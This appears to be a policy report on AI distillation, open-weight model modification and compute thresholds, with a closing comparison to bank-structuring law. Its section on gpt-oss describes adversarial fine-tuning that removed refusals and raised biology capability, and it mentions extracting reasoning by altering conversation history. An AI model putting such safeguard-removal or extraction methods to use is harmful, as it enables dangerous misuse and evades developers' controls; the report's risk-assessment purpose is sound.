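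The article's other example is Moonshot, which expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. That forecast is about chips and doesn't directly concern distillation, although the article presents the two companies together. The evidence that the crackdown slowed anyone is therefore one anonymous remark, which attributes the delay of one model "partly" to the crackdown.

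Chips were scarce well before the American laboratories' crackdown on distillation. Z.AI appealed to chip suppliers for help on 21 February, after launching GLM-5, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 in July because demand had strained its computing power, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026). On 19 November, a Commerce Department rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The rule and the crackdown arrived together, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, so their effects are hard to separate.

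The dates help a little, because Z.AI planned a November release and a rule that took effect on the 19th can hardly explain why training was already behind. Reuters's source said the rule could push the launch into 2027, but that would be a further delay. A general shortage of chips could explain the original delay, as could the ordinary difficulty of training a model four times the size of the last one.

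The two explanations predict different weaknesses. A company that has lost access to a teacher model should still be able to pre-train on schedule, but its models should improve more slowly at the skills it had been copying, such as coding with tools. A company short of chips should train smaller models or finish pre-training late, and it should have trouble serving its customers. Another test is to compare companies that have similar numbers of chips but relied on American models to different degrees. If those that distilled little are equally late, a shortage of chips is the better explanation.

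GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November, will provide some evidence. Z.AI built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If outside tests confirm this for coding and tool use, the safeguards can't have held the company back much, unless it trained on answers collected earlier. The two causes also interact because, as Anthropic points out, large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. The November rule may therefore reduce distillation even if no laboratory improves its defences.

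### Responses that protect the teacher's owner

Lawmakers concerned with safety have a different reason to worry about distillation than the teacher's owner does. Anthropic argues that students are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, which is plausible because a distiller chooses which answers to collect and has no need for refusals. The House committees report that in September an American developer found that Z.AI's newest open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had thought Mythos too dangerous for general release. Whether or not Z.AI's model got this ability through distillation, a safety rule should lead somebody to test such a model before its release.

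None of the American responses to distillation requires that.

| Measure | Status | Consequence for the student's developer | Applies if the teacher's owner gave permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | In force | Loses its accounts; may face a contract claim | No |
| Identity checks and detection | In use, and stricter since October | Loses access | No |
| H.R. 8283 | Bill, not law | Public listing, export restrictions, frozen assets | No |
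| Bill for federal guidance | Bill, not law | None directly | No |
| Commerce Department chip rule | In force since 19 November | Less access to American chips abroad | Yes, if the company is Chinese |

Terms of service are private contracts. An AI company can use them to forbid customers from training competing models on its model's answers, and can close the accounts of those who do, but it can also sell permission. A student model trained with permission may have exactly the same abilities as one trained without it, but nobody has a reason under the contract to test either one.

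Companies enforce those terms through identity checks and detection. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the account types that distillers most often misused, including those for education and startups. Its detection looks for patterns across many accounts, because a request for data analysis looks suspicious only when coordinated accounts send tens of thousands like it. The company also shares technical signs of such campaigns with other laboratories and the authorities. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes further changes in October, including one that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive but, as Martindale notes, they can't do much about transcripts that a laboratory buys from someone else.

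Detection records could still be useful to a safety regulator. A record that a developer had collected 150 million answers about coding would be a good reason to test its next model, however little compute that model used. The European Commission could use such a record as a reason to consider designating a model below its threshold. AI companies currently have no obligation to give the Commission this information.

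The most developed proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. The committee responsible approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, but The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists passage by the full House as pending. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January.

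As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting round access controls, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. The government could infer the purpose from the pattern of requests, for example if many coordinated accounts asked about one skill while a rival model was in development. It would publish a list of attackers and could freeze their assets. A committee of officials would also vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The restrictions would extend to affiliates at least half owned by a listed company, whereas California's compute test has no such rule linking companies.

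FDD Action (2026), which supports the legislation, says the bill would close a loophole that lets China distil American models instead of training its own with restricted chips. This overstates how far distillation replaces training, since student models still need a lot of it, but distillation probably does let developers do more with a limited stock of chips.

The bill covers only foreign attackers and closed, American-owned models, so an American company that distilled Claude through fake accounts would not be an attacker under it. In the version introduced, the Entity List vote covers only attacks that take place after the government completes its first assessment, so the 2026 campaigns would not lead to one, although their operators could face sanctions. Being on the Entity List also seems to do little to keep models off the market. Z.AI was already on it when it released the model that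 worried the House committees.

何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports two expert criticisms of a US bill against AI model theft. The first is that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they vary between companies and can change at any time. The critics would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The second is that the public list could depend too heavily on accusations from AI companies, so the critics want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name. These changes would make the bill fairer to the accused, but it still wouldn't be a safety law.

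The autumn measures follow the same pattern. The agencies' September advisory recommends defences. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a bill introduced in October would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance against distillation. The House committees' November report recommends imposing costs on illicit extraction. Zhou writes that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. The chip rule is the only one of these measures that also affects a student model trained with permission, but it does so by making all Chinese training more difficult, regardless of what a model can do.

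### The complaint that the laboratories copied first

Many people responded to Anthropic's February announcement by pointing out that AI companies had built their own models from books, journalism and computer code, often without asking the people who wrote them. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Johnson, writing about the White House's accusation in July, also calls ownership of the data in AI systems a fraught question.

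Anthropic objects partly to how the laboratories got access. They opened accounts under false identities and evaded a ban on use in China, which is different from reading a public web page. Anthropic also says distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. An author whose books helped train Claude could make much the same complaint about Claude now writing competing books. The argument from fraud is stronger, but it applies only to fraudulent access and doesn't give AI developers a general right to control what people learn from their models' answers.

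This is a serious objection to a law that treats every breach of a company's terms as theft, but it has little force against a safety duty. A student that can write attack software is equally dangerous however its teacher's owner treated authors, and testing the student would not require a court to decide who owned the training data. The duty would also apply to a student that an American company made under licence, so it is harder to dismiss as protection for the leading companies.

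### Where responsibility ends in a chain

Suppose company A trains a closed model above the threshold, B distils from A's model, C from B's, and D from C's. Anyone who wants the teacher's status to affect the student has to specify how far down the chain that effect extends.

The rules that exist or have existed mostly cover B but not C. New York's repealed clause could cover B's model but not C's. H.R. 8283 would also leave out C if B were Chinese, because C would be taking answers from a model that no American owns. Even one step from A, it is unclear whether the bill would cover someone who buys transcripts, because its definition refers to "querying" and the buyer may never have asked Claude anything.

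Stopping at B makes little sense as a safety rule. If each student kept 97% of its teacher's ability, as DistilBERT did under good conditions, D's model would keep 0.97^3, or about 91%, of A's. At 90% per step, it would keep 73%. C could also do better than B by learning from other teachers, and the American agencies say Chinese companies try to take the best features of each leading model. The number of steps from A is therefore a poor guide to what D's model can do.

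A rule that followed every link in the chain would be no better, because it would cover university projects and phone keyboards. Text written by chatbots is now all over the web, so nearly every new language model has learned something indirectly from ChatGPT. It would also be unfair to hold A responsible for D's model if A had forbidden the copying and never heard of D, although A could reasonably be required to protect its own model from extraction.

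A more sensible rule would make each developer responsible for the model it trains and releases, and treat distillation from a teacher only as a reason to test the student. If C's model has lost the dangerous ability, C has no further obligations. If D's model has regained it from another source, D has to address the risk even though C did not. Responsibility would then depend on what each model can do, regardless of how many distillation steps came before it.

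A regulator would still have to find out whose model was the teacher. It could require developers to name any model that supplied a substantial part of their training data, and D could usually answer for C. But if B had used fake accounts, answering honestly would mean admitting it, which could put B on a sanctions list under H.R. 8283. The companies whose student models most need testing would therefore have the strongest reason to say nothing. A safety regulator would do better to test capable models whatever their developers say about the training, and to keep any disclosures about teachers separate from the sanctions process.

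## Fine-tuning and extending open-weight models

A developer that distils another company's model still has to train its own weights. If the other company has published its weights, the developer can instead download them and continue training, keeping the capabilities they already have. The law may or may not count the publisher's training compute toward the developer's total, depending on whether it treats the modified model as new and whoever modified it as its developer.

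### When a changed model becomes a new one

There is no natural boundary between an altered model and a new one, so the law has to specify which changes matter. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the study by Erben and colleagues, compares the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every part. Rewriting all the code that runs a model can leave its answers unchanged, while adjusting a small share of its weights can make it help with requests it used to refuse.

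The EU's choice comes from its general product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. For AI models, the European Commission uses its one-third compute test as a rough guide. According to its *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

A modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties if the original model did not pose systemic risk. It must document the change, summarise the new training data and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model did pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. A modifier that does not meet the test has none of these duties.

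### What a modifier can add

Most fine-tuning adapts a model to a task or a style. A law firm might train a model on 100 million tokens of its old letters. If the model uses 40 billion parameters on each token, this takes

6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^19 operations.

For a base model that took 6 × 10^24 operations, that is one part in 250,000. Pistillo and Villalobos say fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They conclude that it mostly adjusts how a model uses its existing abilities, though it can greatly improve a narrow skill. They mention one exception, a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

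Reinforcement learning can add much more for the compute it uses. OpenAI's o1 gained 29 percentage points on difficult science questions from reasoning training that Epoch AI guesses took less than a tenth of the base model's pre-training compute. OpenAI did this to its own model, but a modifier with similar expertise could do it to a published one. The gain depends on how much of this training the publisher has already done. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, expected only targeted improvements from further training of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because the company had already given it extensive reinforcement learning. A base model released without reasoning training has far more room for improvement.

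Removing safeguards adds no knowledge to a model, but it gives users abilities that the publisher tried to withhold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. A compute limit is almost useless against the loss of safeguards, because a regulator can infer very little from the amount of training about whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

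*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models doesn't address the real weakness. It cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both the open-weight Llama 2 and a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experiment shows that selling fine-tuning access carries the same kind of risk as releasing weights. But a company that keeps the weights can watch how customers use the altered model and shut it down, which a publisher of open weights can't do.

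A modifier can also enlarge a model by adding new parameters and training the result, which is called model expansion. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which expansion saved 20% to 76% of the compute. Many of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and in one the starting model accounted for only 1% of the total compute, so the savings from expanding a modern open-weight model are uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the legal threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, assuming expansion saves half the compute, or to about 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 if lawmakers want to allow for the largest savings.

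Merging is harder to classify legally because it needs almost no training. Suppose someone merges five published models, each trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission's guidelines add up the compute behind merged weights, so the combined model's total is 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold. But the guidelines don't specify which compute counts toward the one-third test. If only the compute spent on merging counts, the person isn't a provider. If the compute behind four of the models counts as modifying the fifth, the modification used four times the original's compute, and the person clearly is a provider.

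### Testing gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous others could make it. Developers had usually tested how often an open model refused harmful requests, which shows little about what the model can do once someone removes its refusals.

The researchers acted as an attacker with technical expertise and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared the results with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model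 reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The original version scored about zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than the human expert baseline. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

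The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level hacking competitions rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, and that training on security problems did not fix these. The original model had also never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.

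OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. The study supports this conclusion reasonably well for the methods it tried, but the researchers used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a patient attacker might have got further. The study probably overstates how far gpt-oss went beyond the models already available, because the researchers did not give the other open models the same hostile training.

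They also warn against judging each release only by comparing it with the previous one. Each open model in a series could be slightly more dangerous than its predecessor, until the risk reaches a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

The method still applies, but the results are also out of date for current models. The Z.AI model that worried the House committees in September 2026 was comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools, five months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos. On this skill, open models were about five months behind the closed model, or perhaps a little more, since Anthropic had Mythos before it announced the restriction. The gap may well differ for other skills. A modifier who starts from a model like Z.AI's has much less to add than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

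### Four limits on modification

The attacker's budget gives a rough idea of what a compute limit would cover. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 operations. That is 12% of the training compute for a base model that took 6 × 10^24 operations.

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed very different limits. The table applies four of them to a base model below the European threshold and to one above the American threshold. The last column shows whether each limit would cover someone who spent a tenth of the compute used to train the smaller model on reinforcement learning.

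| Rule | Limit for a base of 6 × 10^24 | Limit for a base of 1.2 × 10^26 | Covers 6 × 10^23 on the smaller base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's guidelines | 2 × 10^24 (one third) | 4 × 10^25 (one third) | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 9 × 10^23 (15%) | 1.8 × 10^25 (15%) | No |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | 10^23 | 10^23 | Yes |

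The consequences of crossing these limits also differ. In the EU, whoever modifies the model becomes a provider. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, the fine-tuning starts to count towards the ordinary threshold, so someone who modifies a small model may still have no obligations. The treaty draft would prohibit the modification.

Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned model would have counted as a new covered model only if the original had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The fine-tuning also had to take at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning, the result would have been classed as a derivative of the original. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that this clause missed any base model below the 10^26 threshold, however much fine-tuning someone added. A base of 9 × 10^25 operations with another 9 × 10^25 of fine-tuning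 would apparently not have been covered.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the same training takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^19 operations for a model with 1 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10^22 for one with 400 billion. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found a size difference this large, about 400 times, among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models. A fixed limit would treat two modifiers differently for doing the same training on models of different sizes. But a relative limit also allows the largest additions of compute to the most capable models, where a regulator has most reason to worry.

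Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed limit, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a base model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. For the smaller base model in the table, this lowers the limit from 2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of sixty. For the larger one, the limit falls from 4 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. The fixed limit is nearly always stricter than the one-third test, so modifiers can count as providers just because the original publisher kept its compute secret.

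### Where the 15% figure comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise, and looked for the smallest amount of extra compute that would produce a detectable improvement. They started from a pre-training scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. In the data behind that law, the loss varied by about 1%, so they took a fall of 2% as the smallest that one could confidently call an improvement. To multiply the loss by 0.98, compute must rise by a factor of

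0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The calculation measures when an improvement becomes visible against statistical noise, not whether it is dangerous. Another problem is that scaling laws usually include a floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. If the exponent describes only the part above the floor, and the floor makes up 80% of the loss, then a 2% fall in the total is a 10% fall in the remainder. Compute would then have to increase by a factor of 0.9^(−1/0.15) ≈ 2.0.

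For reinforcement learning, the error goes the other way. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pre-training rewards. Reinforcement learning rewards solving problems, so it can greatly improve results without improving the loss. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher on a broad capability index. A formula that converts compute into loss therefore can't show how much reinforcement learning is safe to ignore, and o1's gains from less than 10% suggest that 15% is too high. The 15% figure may be a reasonable compromise, but the derivation gives it little support.

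### The burden on harmless modifiers

One solution is to set the limit much lower, perhaps at 1% for reinforcement learning, but this could burden a very large number of people who do nothing dangerous. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. If only one in a hundred of those Llama versions had exceeded a low limit, a regulator would have had 800 new providers to oversee from one family of models.

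Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. They excluded modified versions and noted that the number of regulated models could therefore be higher. If modified versions were regulated too, an agency able to examine a few hundred models properly might spend most of its time on customer-service chatbots.

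Pistillo and Villalobos answer that their rule would rarely affect small organisations. A model trained with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million by the estimate they used, so 15% of that compute would cost $15 million. They are right about large models, and their rule protects people who modify small ones because the total compute must also pass the threshold. Their answer is less convincing for the treaty's limit of 10^23 operations, which cost about $140,000 at the prices above, an amount many companies and university departments could afford. Someone modifying a small, harmless model would break that limit as easily as someone training a frontier model to write attack software.

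A regulator could set a low limit without covering everyone by applying it only to modifications of fairly capable base models. For instance, it might ask for tests when someone takes a base model trained with more than 10^24 operations and uses more than 1% of that compute on further reinforcement learning. The law firm's modification would still fall far below this limit. The 10^24 figure would need regular revision because efficiency gains keep lowering the compute needed to train a capable base model.

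### Three modifiers in a row

Several modifiers can together go far past a limit that each stays below. Suppose a company publishes a base model that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. Three unrelated companies then improve it in turn, each starting from the previous version and adding 1.9 × 10^24 operations.

| Stage | Total compute so far | Addition as a share of the previous version |
|---|---|---|
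| Published base | 6 × 10^24 | – |
| First modifier | 7.9 × 10^24 | 32% |
| Second modifier | 9.8 × 10^24 | 24% |
| Third modifier | 1.17 × 10^25 | 19% |

Every step is below one third, even if each is measured against the published base, since 1.9 is 32% of 6. Yet the three additions together equal 95% of the base's compute, and the final model exceeds the European threshold.

If the third modifier were a provider, it would have to declare the full 1.17 × 10^25 and notify the Commission. But it doesn't pass the one-third test, and the guidelines' rules for modifiers don't combine successive changes by unrelated companies. On the ordinary reading, nobody is responsible for the final model's systemic risk, because the publisher is still the provider of the base model, which never reached the threshold, and none of the three modifiers is a provider.

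The Commission could still find that the third company had significantly changed the model, but it could defend that decision more easily by pointing to new abilities than to a 19% addition. Oddly, the result also depends on whether the companies can find out or estimate the compute of the version they start from. If they can't, the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22 applies, all three are providers, and the third has to declare a total that it can't calculate.

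Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning that exceeds 15% "in one instance or in the aggregate". All three steps exceed 15%, so a European version of their rule would count them all and put the final model above the threshold. Their wording would also cover a longer series of 10% steps if "aggregate" includes work by different companies, which they don't specify.

A clearer rule would measure all additions since the last version that had a responsible provider. In the example, the second modifier takes the additions to 63% of the base and becomes a provider, though of a model still below 10^25. The count then restarts, so the rule would not cover the third modifier, which adds another 19% to the second's version. To cover it, the law would have to count from the original base or make anyone who knowingly takes a model past 10^25 responsible for the result. The second option seems more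 sensible because it ties responsibility to the threshold itself. Although the third company might object to answering for 9.8 × 10^24 operations that others performed, it chose to build on their work and release the result, and it needs to assess only the model it releases.

Such a chain is possible but not yet common. Each step costs about $2.6 million at the prices used above, and the Commission expects few current modifications to pass its test. The gap will matter more as modifiers spend more on reinforcement learning.

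### Judging a modification by changed behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest testing directly how much a modification changed the model. The method they prefer gives each model a score in each of four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a and b are the scores before and after the change. If d exceeds a chosen limit, the altered model could count as new.

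This measure works well for chains. Suppose the limit is 1, and each of the three modifiers raises a different score by 0.4. Each change is below the limit, but the distance from the published base to the final model is 1.2. The regulator can find this distance by testing those two models or by adding up the three reported changes, which gives the exact figure as long as no modifier reverses another's improvement. A measure based only on the largest change in any one domain would give 0.4 for the whole chain, which is below the limit.

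Broad scores are much less suitable for detecting a narrow danger. If a model became much better at one part of virology, its scores in all four domains might barely change. Removing its safeguards wouldn't change the scores either, because its capabilities would be the same. In OpenAI's altered gpt-oss, for example, refusals disappeared while general abilities stayed roughly the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change without its capabilities changing, and suggest adding measures of those tendencies in future work.

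Pacchiardi and colleagues' second method compares, question by question, the probabilities the two models give to each option in a multiple-choice test. It corrects for agreement by chance and produces a similarity score between −1 and 1. A regulator could run it on questions about one dangerous subject. They think it less suitable for the AI Act because general-purpose models do many things and no selection of tests covers them all. That supports using broad scores to decide whether a model is new in general, but a regulator looking for dangerous modifications would do better with narrow tests, including tests of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

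Neither method includes a limit, and Pacchiardi and colleagues regard setting one as a policy choice. They also expect the testing to be moderately burdensome, and it would be unreasonable to require it from everyone who uploads a modified Llama. As a less burdensome alternative, they propose experiments to find which easily measured quantities predict changes in behaviour. Researchers would apply one technique to several models in varying amounts, measure the change each time, and look for a pattern. Compute might predict the effects of some techniques better than others.

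This would allow separate compute limits for reinforcement learning and for ordinary fine-tuning, based on evidence about each. But researchers would need to repeat the experiments as techniques improve, and a skilled modifier might get more from the same compute than they did.

### What the original publisher can do

Rules for modifiers don't reach people who intend to misuse a model, because they won't register as providers. The publisher is much easier to find but loses most of its influence when it releases the weights. *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as having "no undo button".

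Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once people have downloaded a model, the publisher can't see what they use it for, trace misuse to a particular user or force anyone to install a corrected version. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, whose own open model had worried the House committees two months earlier.

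Some duties after release would still be useful. A publisher can report incidents it hears about, warn users about newly discovered flaws and offer a repaired version, which responsible companies will probably install. It can also restrict dangerous uses in its licence. This won't stop a criminal, but it lets the publisher sue an identifiable company with assets if that company breaks the terms. The Commission allows reasonable safety terms of this kind without withdrawing the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models.

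The publisher has far more influence before release, so that is the best time to consider modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can prove a given amount of fine-tuning could never change a model beyond a certain point, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The practical alternative is to attempt the worst modifications in advance, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and decide whether to release the model based on what the altered version can do.

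Tse and colleagues argue that extra caution should start at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, because the publisher can't add protections later. They also point out that very large models take substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune, so misuse of the most capable ones is likely to come from well-resourced groups. OpenAI's test fits that description quite well, since it assumed a budget of millions. Stricter release rules would hinder researchers, who use open weights to study how models work, and defenders, who run them on their own machines to look for security flaws.

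The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess those risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission believes the provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third compute threshold will change the risks, which seems to imply that smaller modifications are partly the provider's concern. But the publisher in the example, whose base model used 6 × 10^24 operations, has no duty to assess these risks unless the Commission designates its model. Neither the publisher nor the three modifiers therefore have to test what the base model might become.

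Requiring publishers to disclose how much compute they used would at least help modifiers learn how close they are to the threshold. A publisher of an open-source model without systemic risk does not have to give technical documentation to those who build on it. It must publish information about the model's architecture and a summary of its training data. A modifier may be able to estimate the compute from these, but a published figure would be simpler and more reliable. If each modifier added its own compute to that figure when it released a new version, the third company in the chain would know that it was about to pass 10^25.

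## How financial, merger and tax law deal with avoidance of thresholds

Financial, merger and tax law have had much longer than AI regulation to deal with people who split large transactions into smaller ones. They use two main methods, which are to add the pieces together whatever the reason for the split, or to penalise or disregard splits made to avoid a duty. The first is easier to apply, but anyone who knows exactly which pieces are added together can plan around it. The second covers more, but it requires evidence of intent, and officials have sometimes punished people who had done nothing else wrong.

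### Cash deposits and the $10,000 report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, an American bank must file a report with the Treasury when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash. Investigators use the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. The customer doesn't have to file anything.

Splitting the cash between several visits on the same day doesn't prevent a report. Under *Aggregation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of its branches count together. Suppose a shop owner pays in $4,000 in the morning and $3,500 at another branch at noon, and an employee pays in $3,000 for the owner that afternoon. The total is

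$4,000 + $3,500 + $3,000 = $10,500,

so a bank that knows of all three deposits must file a report. The owner's reasons make no difference. But if the employee waits until the next day, the totals are $7,500 and $3,000, and the bank has nothing to add up to $10,000.

FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, has ruled on harder cases. In *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), a customer gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so it had to report them. In *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated companies are separate customers even if they have the same owner, but a bank can set this presumption aside if the companies share staff and premises or pay each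 other's bills. In FinCEN's example, two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, and the bank reports $11,000. This seems better than always adding affiliates' deposits together, which would be unfair to an owner of two unrelated businesses, or never adding them, which would invite people to set up companies to avoid reporting.

Congress created the offence of structuring, which means arranging cash transactions to evade a reporting requirement, in 1986, after several appeals courts had refused to treat split transactions as a crime. According to the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's *Structuring*, the offence covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more banks and on one or more days, if the person's purpose is to evade the report. The maximum sentence in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* is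 five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

The bank still has to distinguish structuring from ordinary business. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and the same amount on Wednesday, the examiners tell banks not to assume this is structuring. The bank should look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer. A café that takes in about $5,000 a day might well make those deposits without thinking of the threshold.

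### What Waldemar Ratzlaf had to know

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court had to decide how much a defendant must know to be convicted. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a Reno casino in October 1988. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, and an official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. A casino employee then went with him to local banks, where he learned that they had the same duty. He bought cashier's cheques for $9,500 each at different banks and used eight of them to pay $76,000 of the debt.

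Ratzlaf admitted he had split the money to avoid the reports, but said he hadn't known that splitting it was illegal. The Court ruled for him 5–4. The penalty applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that "willfully" would add nothing unless the government had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

The majority also argued that people may have fairly innocent reasons to split deposits. It gave the example of a small business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks a report would make a tax audit more likely. Others might fear that a record of their cash would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Justice Blackmun, writing for the minority, answered that anyone convicted of structuring already knows that the government wants this information and has acted to withhold it. He predicted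 that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible.

He was at least partly right. According to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that the defendants knew the law, and people already convicted began to challenge their convictions. The long-term damage might have been smaller, because later investigations could have looked for this evidence from the start. But in September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and split the transactions to evade it, but not that the defendant knew splitting them was illegal.

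### Legal money that the government seized

The lower standard of proof made it easier to punish people whose money was legal. The government can also take money involved in structuring through civil forfeiture, which requires no criminal conviction. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found that the government had taken $17.1 million in 231 cases involving money from legal sources. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* adds that such cases made up 91% of the 278 sampled investigations in which auditors could identify the source of the money.

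The IRS had relied mainly on a pattern of deposits just below $10,000 to justify a seizure, and usually interviewed the owner only afterwards. Such a pattern is a good reason to question the owner, but the IRS often treated it as proof of wrongdoing. In 54 investigations, the owner had a realistic defence or explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered it.

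The IRS largely stopped seizing legal money for structuring (splitting deposits) in October 2014. Congress went further in 2019. The U.S. Code's *Search and forfeiture of monetary instruments* now allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime, though structuring legal money is still an offence. An owner who asks for a court hearing must normally get one within 30 days.

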